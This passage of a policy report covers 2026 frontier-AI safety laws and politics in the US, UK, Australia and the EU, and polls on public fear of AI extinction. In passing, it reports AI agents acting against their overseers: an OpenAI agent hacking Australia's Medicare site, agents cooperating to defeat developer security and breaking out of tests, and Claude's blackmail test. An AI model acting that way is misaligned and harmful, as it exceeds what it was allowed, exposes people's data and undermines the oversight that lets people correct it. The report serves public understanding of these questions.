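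The amended act dropped the bar on release and adopted a definition of catastrophic risk that *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, treats as virtually identical to California's. In return, the sponsors got a requirement that developers report incidents within 72 hours, fines of up to $3 million for repeat offenders, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules and is funded by fees on the developers.

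Hochul talked about transparency and a "unified benchmark" among the leading technology states. The bill's sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, were blunter. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), they named bioweapons and automated crime as the risks and attacked "big tech oligarchs". For loss of control, they borrowed a line from the International AI Safety Report about society "losing control over general-purpose AI", as members of Congress have borrowed from Bengio and Hinton.

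Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, follows the template and adds an annual audit. Each large developer must hire an independent firm to check its compliance and must publish a report of the result. Auditors cannot have a financial interest in the outcome, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
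|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting most serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

TechNet, an industry coalition, complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, thought the audit was too narrow. He said a company could write a weak safety plan, follow it exactly and pass, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". The two complaints are hard to resolve together, because an auditor who checks only whether a company kept its own promises makes fewer subjective judgments but is also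 less likely to find a dangerous model.

Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that the bill passed the Illinois House unanimously and that only five senators, all Republicans, opposed it. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. (She gives the damage threshold as $1 million, which would make a catastrophe of one burnt warehouse. It is $1 billion.)

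At the signing, Governor JB Pritzker accused Congress and the president of serving special interests. Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, said the harms weren't theoretical, and cited "the first AI-inspired mass shooting" and an attack on a water utility in which somebody had used AI. As he described them, neither clearly fits the law. A shooting doesn't involve any of the weapons the law lists, and an attack that a person directs doesn't meet its condition of no human oversight. Mary Edly-Allen, the Senate sponsor, came closer to the fear of misaligned systems when she joked that an AI taught to fish "might just empty the whole river trying to figure out how".

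### What California added in September 2026

Newsom signed two more bills on September 9, 2026, the day after Coxon's resignation. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations", expert bodies that assess AI systems for risk. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and sets rules to keep them independent, such as a ban on auditing their own earlier work.

Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the incentive is legal protection: a company sued over harm from its model can cite the audit, though the court needn't treat it as decisive. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that industry can't be expected to "grade its own homework", although the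 laws still allow it to. The Business Software Alliance nevertheless opposed both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), because California would have its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills.

Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, came closest of these sponsors to speaking of extinction. "Just this week we learned" that the most powerful systems "pose real threats to humanity", he said in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. He had presumably learned this from Coxon, who had made a forecast rather than a discovery.

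Nine days later, California Governor Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which refers to "apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons" and to AI agents that worked together to defeat their developers' security. He had mentioned nothing like this when he signed SB 53 a year earlier. The bioweapons claim is about intent, since an attempt doesn't show that AI made success more likely.

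Newsom ordered officials to consult experts and report by November 16 on four possible changes to the law. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch* (2026) lists the changes, which could require developers to accept verifiers inside their laboratories, let outsiders check their safety filings, build a kill switch, and report loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack". The last requirement would close the gap that the Assembly's amendments had opened.

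Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the order doesn't itself require a kill switch. Newsom acknowledged that the term "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", in The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*. Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement. He could reasonably say that the evidence had changed since then, and Wiener could reply with equal reason that the state had lost two years it could have spent defining the term.

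On September 30 Newsom dealt with pathogens more directly. He signed AB 1864, which requires companies that make synthetic genes to verify their customers and check what they are sending out. It puts into state law much of what the signatories of the June letter had asked of Congress, although a state can't easily police a supplier that does no business there. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) gives the measure one line, below new rules on workplace surveillance and deepfakes, and promises to keep biological tools "out of the wrong hands". (Newsom also signed an order that day declaring that California would go on calling artificial intelligence "artificial intelligence".)

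### The attempts to override state law

Congress can preempt these laws, meaning override them with a federal rule, and it nearly blocked them before any existed. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass Trump's budget bill, which included a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, championed a version that used federal broadband money to pressure states to comply. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the clause, with Tillis casting the only vote against.

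Catastrophic risk played a small part in that defeat. Blackburn mostly wanted to protect children and musicians. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had voted for the House bill without noticing the clause. She came closer to raising catastrophic risk when she said that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years and that it was dangerous to tie the states' hands. Amodei made the full argument in the New York Times, citing Claude's blackmail test and saying a ten-year ban was too blunt when the technology was changing so fast.

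House Republican leaders tried again that autumn, through the annual defence bill, and failed. In December, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. A president can't repeal a state law, so he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, threatened some of their broadband funding and asked for a preemption bill. He exempted child-safety laws from that request but not laws on catastrophic risk. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Bores boasted that they had defeated Trump's attempt to create "a Wild West for AI".

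People who favour preemption seldom argue about catastrophe. They usually say that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies down. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the industry, called an early version of the RAISE Act "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic", according to Global Relay. That complaint is much weaker against these laws because Illinois and New York copied California so closely. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told Illinois senators that the three states could help create a "de facto national direction of travel". California and Illinois also prevent patchworks within their own borders by forbidding their cities to regulate frontier AI.

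A better argument for a federal rule is that a pandemic or an escaped model wouldn't stop at a state border, and that Washington has the intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories to judge such risks. Newsom rejected part of this argument in his 2024 veto message, writing that California had a role in national security risks, at least while Congress did nothing. Mark Warner took a middle position after Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release, telling Raw Story that preemption makes sense "only if you've got strong guardrails" (*Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*). Cruz told the same reporter that AI carries "very real downside risks", but preemption was still one of his priorities. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that by September Cruz was negotiating a safety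 bill with Klobuchar and Thune, and that people close to the talks said Coxon's resignation had largely prompted it.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether federal law should set a minimum or a maximum for state rules. Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's rules "as a floor", which states could build on. Americans for Responsible Innovation fears that Congress will copy SB 53 and forbid states from passing anything stronger. All three states would let companies follow an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's own, if Congress creates one. Illinois would allow this only if the federal standard requires outside audits at least as rigorous as its own.

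## Elected leaders outside the United States

A British prime minister warned of both loss of human control and engineered pathogens almost two years before California passed a law about them. At the end of November 2026, Britain had no such law. Its leaders have changed which danger they stress, but they have consistently preferred testing AI models to regulating the companies that make them.

### Sunak and the Bletchley Declaration

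Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, spoke at the Royal Society in London on October 26, 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), the first danger he listed was that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. He listed loss of control through superintelligence last, and said it might happen in "the most unlikely but extreme cases."

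Like many American politicians, Sunak used the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had quoted it to the European Parliament six weeks earlier. But Sunak added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this risk and that some experts think it will never happen. This was a fair account of the evidence, since one of the papers his government released with the speech said that nobody could rule out an existential threat from badly controlled AI, but that many experts considered it very unlikely.

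Sunak complained that only the companies were testing AI for safety and that competition gave them reasons to hurry. Blumenthal and Altman had discussed a licensing agency in response to similar worries. Sunak instead said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. He founded the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models. Without a law, the institute couldn't require companies to give it access to their models or stop them from selling one it found dangerous.

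The following week, 28 countries, including China and the United States, joined the European Union in endorsing *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). It attributes the risks of frontier AI to "intentional misuse" or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

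The declaration doesn't mention extinction, superintelligence or weapons, all words Sunak had used in his speech. Its phrase "issues of control" could mean anything from a chatbot that ignores an instruction to a machine that nobody can stop, which presumably made it easier for so many governments to agree. The declaration also lets each country choose its own rules.

### Labour turns to security and growth

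Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In January 2025 Keir Starmer's government published a plan to spread AI through the economy. In February it declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration, and three days after the summit ended it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement's examples of the institute's concerns included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, but not loss of control, which the institute continued to study. The bioweapons warning fitted the new emphasis on security easily because stopping terrorists is already part of national security.

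In October 2025, a witness told a parliamentary inquiry that the government had reportedly delayed its consultation on the promised bill and had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", according to a transcript published by the UK Parliament. There was still no bill when Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026.

That autumn Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the lack of a bill by claiming that Britain has already effectively banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacks the necessary energy and data centres, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a leading language model there (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

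An electricity shortage isn't a ban, and the government is trying to end the shortage because it wants more data centres. John Buyers, a lawyer who specialises in AI, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but usually not a criminal charge. Copyright law also does little about models trained abroad. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the use of its pictures, it dropped its training claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

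### The campaign for binding rules

ControlAI, a campaign group based in Britain, has organised much of the pressure on the government. By December 2025, more than 100 MPs and members of the House of Lords had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has put several of the group's ideas before Parliament. In May 2026 he proposed a "kill switch" amendment to a cybersecurity bill. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that the amendment would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Operators would have to install shutdown equipment and practise using it, and could challenge a shutdown in the High Court. Eleven MPs supported the amendment, including John McDonnell on the Labour left and George Freeman,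 a former Conservative science minister. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a version in the House of Lords in September.

Lieu and Moran want AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Sobel would give that power to the government, which makes sense if the company is the problem. But a British minister could switch off only data centres in Britain, and an American company's agents might be running in Texas. The British government rejected Sobel's idea, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* argues that such a switch can work only if countries agree on when and how to use it.

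On September 8, the day Coxon resigned, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The bill's definition, quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, covers AI able to seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities. This avoids the question of how many human skills a machine must surpass, which was a problem for Sanders and Casar, but it is as hard to test as their clause on systems that could disempower humanity. The bill would therefore also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", much as the American bill does.

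ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill and advised on the one by Sanders and Casar, according to the Turkish site Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. This explains the resemblance and makes the two bills weak evidence that legislators in different countries reached the same conclusion independently. Both bills would also require their governments to seek a global treaty. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, admits that a national law can't stop someone from building superintelligence elsewhere.

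Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill. They included 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service and members of several parties (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the next debate for November 13, but such bills rarely become law without the government's help.

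### Two committees ask for a law

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers that called for a broad AI law on September 14. Its report is mostly about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge machines' decisions about them. But Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* explains that the committee also wants to prohibit developing very powerful AI that might evade human control. The committee gives both artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as examples, so its ban might reach further than Sobel's own bill. It left the details to a public consultation.

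The committee's report suggests that talk of extinction need not distract politicians from present harms. Lord Alton wrote in *Joint Committee on Human Rights Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Alton, 2025) that he quoted Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton on existential threats when he chaired part of the inquiry in 2025. The committee still spent most of its report on present harms, and proposed one law and one regulator to cover both these harms and existential threats. Not every witness agreed that the law needed changing. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection, thought existing legislation could cope with AI's threat to privacy.

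The government missed its deadline to respond, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. By then the House of Commons business committee, on which Labour has a majority, had reached a similar conclusion on economic grounds. *Guardrails for growth*, published on November 18, argued that Britain will get AI's economic benefits only if people trust the technology, and that agents breaking out of tests had damaged that trust (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026).

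A House of Commons select committee asked for a regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, that could pause risky training and testing as well as block a product's release. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists ten gaps the committee found in British safeguards. One is that there is no duty to report near misses, a requirement California's legislators deliberately left out of their own law. Developers told the committee they wouldn't release unsafe models, but each company sets its own safety standard and judges whether it has met it.

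### Burnham's tipping point

Commentators quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* said AI was a minor concern for Burnham when he took office. On November 30 he told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees, that AI was at a "tipping point". He was worried about self-improving AI, a concern Moran had expressed in Congress 17 months earlier.

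Burnham relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's conclusion that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. The institute believed this but remained "highly uncertain", a qualification Burnham read aloud. His written statement said the world was "approaching" a tipping point, which fits the institute's uncertainty better than his remark to MPs that "we're at" one.

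He also cited a cyberattack that had forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline, and said the attackers had used AI tools. Investigators had not yet established who was responsible. If he is right, the attack is evidence that people misuse AI, but not that AI can improve itself or escape control.

Sunak's speech had put misuse ahead of loss of control, but Burnham made loss of control his main subject. He mentioned misuse in general terms, as a need to keep AI from "bad actors". His office's account, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), does not mention biological weapons.

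Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should report what they know about the risks, and independent experts should check how developers manage them. The fourth principle is a broader aim, that the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. At home, he announced a cabinet committee and more money for testing and cyber defence, and asked companies to be open with the institute. He did not announce the law that both parliamentary committees had requested.

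### An agent in Australia's Medicare website

Burnham was mostly warning about future systems, while Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, was responding to an incident that had already happened. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked a website belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Albanese disclosed the hack in September and called it "obviously unacceptable", Global News reported. He said the agent had opened both public and non-public files, which leaves unclear whether it opened patients' records.

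Albanese was also unhappy about how the government had found out. OpenAI had sent an email to a department's generic address on September 10, about three months after the hack. He called Altman to express Australia's "extreme concern", and set up a task force to examine whether the government's procedures could handle cyber incidents involving AI. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend".

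He responded to the Hugging Face break-in more narrowly than many American politicians did. He described an intrusion, identified the company responsible and ordered a review, without predicting human extinction. His claims stayed close to the evidence, but his remedy was also narrow, because a task force on Australia's procedures can't change how OpenAI tests its agents in the United States.

The American state laws wouldn't have helped him much either, because companies report incidents under them only to the states' own officials. If an agent opens a foreign government's files, that government has to rely on the company to tell it, and to send the notice to an address that somebody checks.

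### What the European Union wrote into law

The European Union already has binding rules on both dangers in the AI Act, which the European Parliament and national governments adopted in 2024. The act's preamble repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also mentions AI that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to develop, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

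The act's enforceable articles use a broader term, "systemic risk", which covers serious harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Sanders and Casar chose the same threshold for their pause, but the European law allows companies to cross it and requires them to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also apply these duties to a smaller model that it judges equally capable.

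A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives companies one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: weapons of the kinds named in the preamble, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This definition is closer to the UN panel's loose one than to the strict one Bengio and colleagues use.

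Members of the European Parliament have been more cautious in public than these texts might suggest. In April 2023, a dozen of those working on the act asked von der Leyen and Biden to call a world summit on powerful AI. They were responding to a Future of Life Institute open letter that demanded a pause. They distanced themselves from its more alarming passages but agreed that the subject needed urgent political attention. In March 2025, several of the act's negotiators objected to a draft of the code because it made it optional to check for some risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Like Lofgren in California, they worried that officials would neglect present harms.

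The act is weaker on pathogens than its preamble implies. Its rules for powerful models cover general-purpose AI, so a specialised tool that writes only DNA, like the one used to design the bacteriophages, would probably fall outside them. The Commission proposed separate controls on dangerous synthetic DNA in December 2025, as part of a biotechnology law. Virkkunen said in October that the Commission considers the existing act sufficient for rogue AI.

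### Compared with Washington

British politicians tend to blame fewer people than Sanders or Hawley do. Sobel's supporters call superintelligence a security threat, his committee talks about rights, and the business committee talks about trust and growth. None of them says much about "oligarchs". This may be partly because a parliamentary report, unlike a campaign speech, needs the agreement of several parties.

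Burnham also had an advantage over American politicians because he could quote a public body that tests AI models itself and doesn't sell them. Members of Congress have mostly quoted company employees, company heads and a few famous scientists. The British body's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth as much, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). This makes Sunak's decision to pay for expertise before passing laws look better, although the institute still depends on companies for access.

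Foreign leaders have less power over AI companies. Most leading developers are American, and Google DeepMind, based in London, has an American owner. The EU can set conditions for selling to its 450 million people, but Britain and Australia have smaller markets. Burnham's plan needs Trump's support because the G20 works by consensus, but Trump told the UN in September that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI".

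### What 33 parliaments say about AI and work

Speeches by prominent leaders may not be typical of what legislators say about AI. Chueri and Törnberg provide the broadest evidence so far, though it concerns AI and work rather than catastrophic risk. They collected 1,514,950 speeches made in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A search for words related to AI and automation found 19,411 possible matches. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to pick out the 5,317 that concerned work and to label each by whether it presented AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers and by what the speaker wanted to do. The model's input did not include the speaker's party. A person also classified 538 speeches and agreed with the model on whether a speech was relevant in 97.8% of cases.

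The study can't show how often politicians warn about catastrophe. It excluded 14,094 speeches that weren't about work, which would almost certainly include any warning about an engineered pathogen. It ended before the Hugging Face break-in and mostly covers debates in lower houses, so it leaves out Sanders's Senate speeches, the House of Lords and committee hearings.

When politicians discussed AI and work, 55.2% of the remedies they mentioned involved investing in AI or helping people adopt it, 21.8% regulating or restricting it, and 20.6% training. Only 2.3% involved compensating people who lose out. In Canada, a Liberal linked public investment in AI to future jobs, while a member of the left-wing New Democratic Party wanted unemployment insurance for workers replaced by AI. The regulation they discussed often had little to do with catastrophic risk, and its largest topic was copyright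 and the protection of creative work and the media.

The parties differed mainly in their diagnosis of AI as a threat or an opportunity. Among speeches with a clear diagnosis, about nine in ten from the radical left called AI a threat to workers, while 80 to 86% of those from conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties presented it as an opportunity. Speakers who saw a threat usually wanted regulation, and those who saw an opportunity overwhelmingly wanted investment. This fits Benford and Snow's point that a diagnosis limits which remedies seem reasonable, though a politician might also choose the remedy first and then find a danger to justify it.

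Parties do not necessarily divide the same way over catastrophic risk. A Conservative who welcomes AI in offices can still fear that it will escape control, and several Conservatives signed the letter supporting Sobel's ban. In Washington, Hawley and Moran are both Republicans.

Chueri and Törnberg also found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity and less likely to want restrictions, after accounting for ideology, country and year. Labour's record on frontier AI looked similar for two years. It promised binding rules in opposition, then concentrated on growth in power. Burnham has since departed from that pattern in his statements about the danger, but not yet in his legislative proposals.

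## What polls find the public fears

Governor Wes Moore said in November 2026 that voters hate AI because they fear losing control. Pollsters had been asking Americans about such fears all year. The share who worry that AI could end the human race ranges from about a quarter to about three quarters across polls, mostly because the questions are worded differently.

### One fear and three figures

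In September, 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In an October survey for ABC, the Washington Post and the research company Ipsos, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). In an earlier poll for The Argument, an online magazine, 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

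The sample and dates for the Quinnipiac poll come from Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. Those for the ABC poll come from *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, The Pulse of NH's reprint of ABC's article.

| Poll | Sample | Dates in 2026 | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 1,202 adults | September 24–27 | How concerned they were that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
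| ABC News | 2,545 adults (half of them for some questions) | October 9–13 | How high the risk of human extinction was | 33% high |
| The Argument | 3,008 registered voters | May 29–June 3 | How likely AI was to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |

The same belief could count as worry in the Quinnipiac and ABC polls but not in The Argument's. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 15% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which is consistent with Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. She would tell Quinnipiac that she was concerned. She would probably tell ABC that the risk was high, since few people would board a plane with a 15% chance of crashing. But she would not tell The Argument that extinction was likely, because she thinks it probably won't happen.

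The research company Public First questioned 2,064 adults for Politico in the week after Coxon resigned. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. A headline writer could truthfully report 17%, 37% or 63%, depending on which answers were counted. The 37% is close to the 33% who told ABC that the risk was high and the 38% who told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned. So roughly a third of Americans seem to take the danger very seriously, and perhaps another third worry about it less intensely.

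The polls also used different methods. The Argument surveyed only registered voters, and ABC used a standing panel that Ipsos recruits at random. The Quinnipiac University Poll interviews people by telephone, according to its March release, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such differences can shift a result by a few points, but they are unlikely to explain a 40-point gap.

It is risky to read a trend into these figures. The Argument's poll came before the Hugging Face break-in and ABC's came after, but the rise from 27% to 33% doesn't show that the break-in made people more afraid, because the two pollsters asked different questions of different groups. Quinnipiac's 2023 and 2026 figures aren't comparable either. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023) reported that 54% of Americans told Quinnipiac in May 2023 that AI would threaten humanity, while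 31% said it would help. Someone who expected AI to cure diseases but might also fear it had to choose one of those answers in 2023, but could say "concerned" in 2026.

Leaving out a middle answer can also make the public look more hostile to AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that answer, while 39% said it does more harm. Gallup asked about society instead of daily life, so the extra option may not account for the whole difference.

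Whether fear of AI appears bipartisan depends on the question pollsters ask. In ABC's poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In Politico's, majorities of both Kamala Harris's voters (70%) and Trump's (60%) saw at least a moderate risk.

### People who use AI worry Americans more than AI alone

Quinnipiac also asked Americans which of the two dangers concerned them more. In the September poll, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen. Misuse led even though the poll took place only a month after OpenAI published its agents' reasoning, when rogue agents had been in the news for weeks.

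The 33% includes only Americans who fear AI acting by itself more than they fear people misusing it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from the week before Quinnipiac's, didn't make respondents choose between the two. It found most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using the models to do harm.

The answer "people using AI to harm humanity" covers much more than bioterrorism, so these results may be less encouraging than they look for politicians who warn about bioweapons. That answer could also mean a government spying on its citizens or a company replacing its workers. Someone who had just listened to Sanders on the "oligarchs" could pick it as readily as someone who had listened to Cotton on DNA orders.

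ABC asked about more specific risks. In its poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it. Only 33% saw a high risk of extinction. The hacking item covers both of the report's dangers, since a criminal could direct the attack or an agent could carry it out unprompted, as OpenAI's did. The item on decisions is about dependence on AI rather than failure to shut it down. It suggests that Moore was right about voters fearing a loss of control, but that more of them fear losing control of their own lives than fear a machine taking over.

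In a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). A person can want AI kept under control without expecting it to escape, so this result doesn't prove that the public fears rogue AI. About as many people said that protecting workers was a priority.

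### Who asks about bioweapons

None of the five risks in ABC's article is an engineered pathogen. The clearest poll questions about AI and biological weapons come from groups that campaign for regulation.

Demand Progress, a progressive group that has fought attempts to block state AI laws, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults in September 2025. The survey, *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, giving as examples biological, chemical, radioactive or nuclear weapons "or blackmailing users". Of the respondents, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. Someone who had read about Claude's attempt to blackmail an engineer could have answered yes without thinking of viruses. It is also hard to deny that a technology "could" have some dangerous use.

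The AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) includes a choice between no regulation and mandatory guardrails against extreme risks, with bioweapons and escape from human control as the two examples. Respondents preferred mandatory guardrails by 78% to 8%. Because the institute put both dangers into one option, the result doesn't show which of them, if either, persuaded people.

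Neither poll measures how many Americans fear an AI-assisted pandemic, and weaker evidence is mixed. The Daily Signal's *Less Than 1 in 10 Say the US Is Fully Prepared* reports a poll of 800 voters for the group Defend Forgotten America, in which bioterrorism worried people more than Russia, China or border security did. But people can fear bioterrorism without connecting it to AI. On the Effective Altruism Forum, under the heading *survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of ai*, a commenter was surprised by a survey in which the public expected AI to improve biosecurity over the next five years. Those respondents may have been thinking of vaccines, and some may not have known the word "biosecurity".

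### How campaigners word their questions

The AI Policy Institute favours a cautious approach to AI, Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported when the institute released its first survey. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes its research as independent. When the institute published a poll of battleground districts in January 2026, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who had testified to Congress the year before, said "we need AI legislation now" (AI Policy Institute, *New Polling*, 2026).

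Many of the institute's questions are fair. For instance, its June poll told voters that critics think government testing of AI models could give officials too much influence over private companies and slow American AI. Voters supported testing by 59% to 23%. In six questions that presented both sides this way, support ranged from 55% to 70%.

Support was higher when the institute offered a statement without a counterargument. In one case, 84% of voters agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. Voters who wanted Congress to be careful but doubted that the risk was serious had no way to say so. Two other statements also had no counterargument. The one about an off switch drew 86% agreement, and the one about proving control before building AI smarter than humans drew 82%. By then the same voters had answered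 two questions that mentioned bioweapons and nuclear attacks. An off switch may be more popular than a testing programme, but the wording surely raised support.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) presents a survey of 2,000 adults that the Future of Life Institute commissioned in the autumn of 2025. Respondents first read a long description of "Superhuman AI". It mentioned benefits and risks, along with many researchers' view that such systems could follow within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts. Respondents then judged whether each of six risks was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 66% said the potential extinction of humanity was.

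The extinction figure is less striking beside those for the other risks. The "transformation of human society and values" got 61%, and all six risks fell between those two figures. If people had seriously pictured everyone dying, extinction should have scored far above social change. Meanwhile, 67% thought solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop the same technology. The survey seems to have measured general unease about AI, and probably some confusion, since 23% called possible extinction a bad reason not to build it.

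Bryson Gillette also found that people who knew more about AI were more worried. Of those with high knowledge scores, 79% considered extinction a good reason to hold back, compared with 48% of those with low scores. But respondents earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so those who had already heard and accepted warnings about AI would tend to score higher. People who used AI daily or worked in technology were more open than others to unrestricted development.

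### Slow down or stop?

Independent pollsters also find strong support for regulation. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, 13% thought it would be bad, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

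More Americans want to slow AI development than to stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four possible speeds, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News found the same preference. Support for stopping is much higher when pollsters don't offer slowing as an option.

| Poll | What people could choose instead | Support for stopping |
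|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory guardrails | 21% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Three other speeds, including slowing down | 30% |
| Politico and Public First, September 2026 | Continuing development | 48% |
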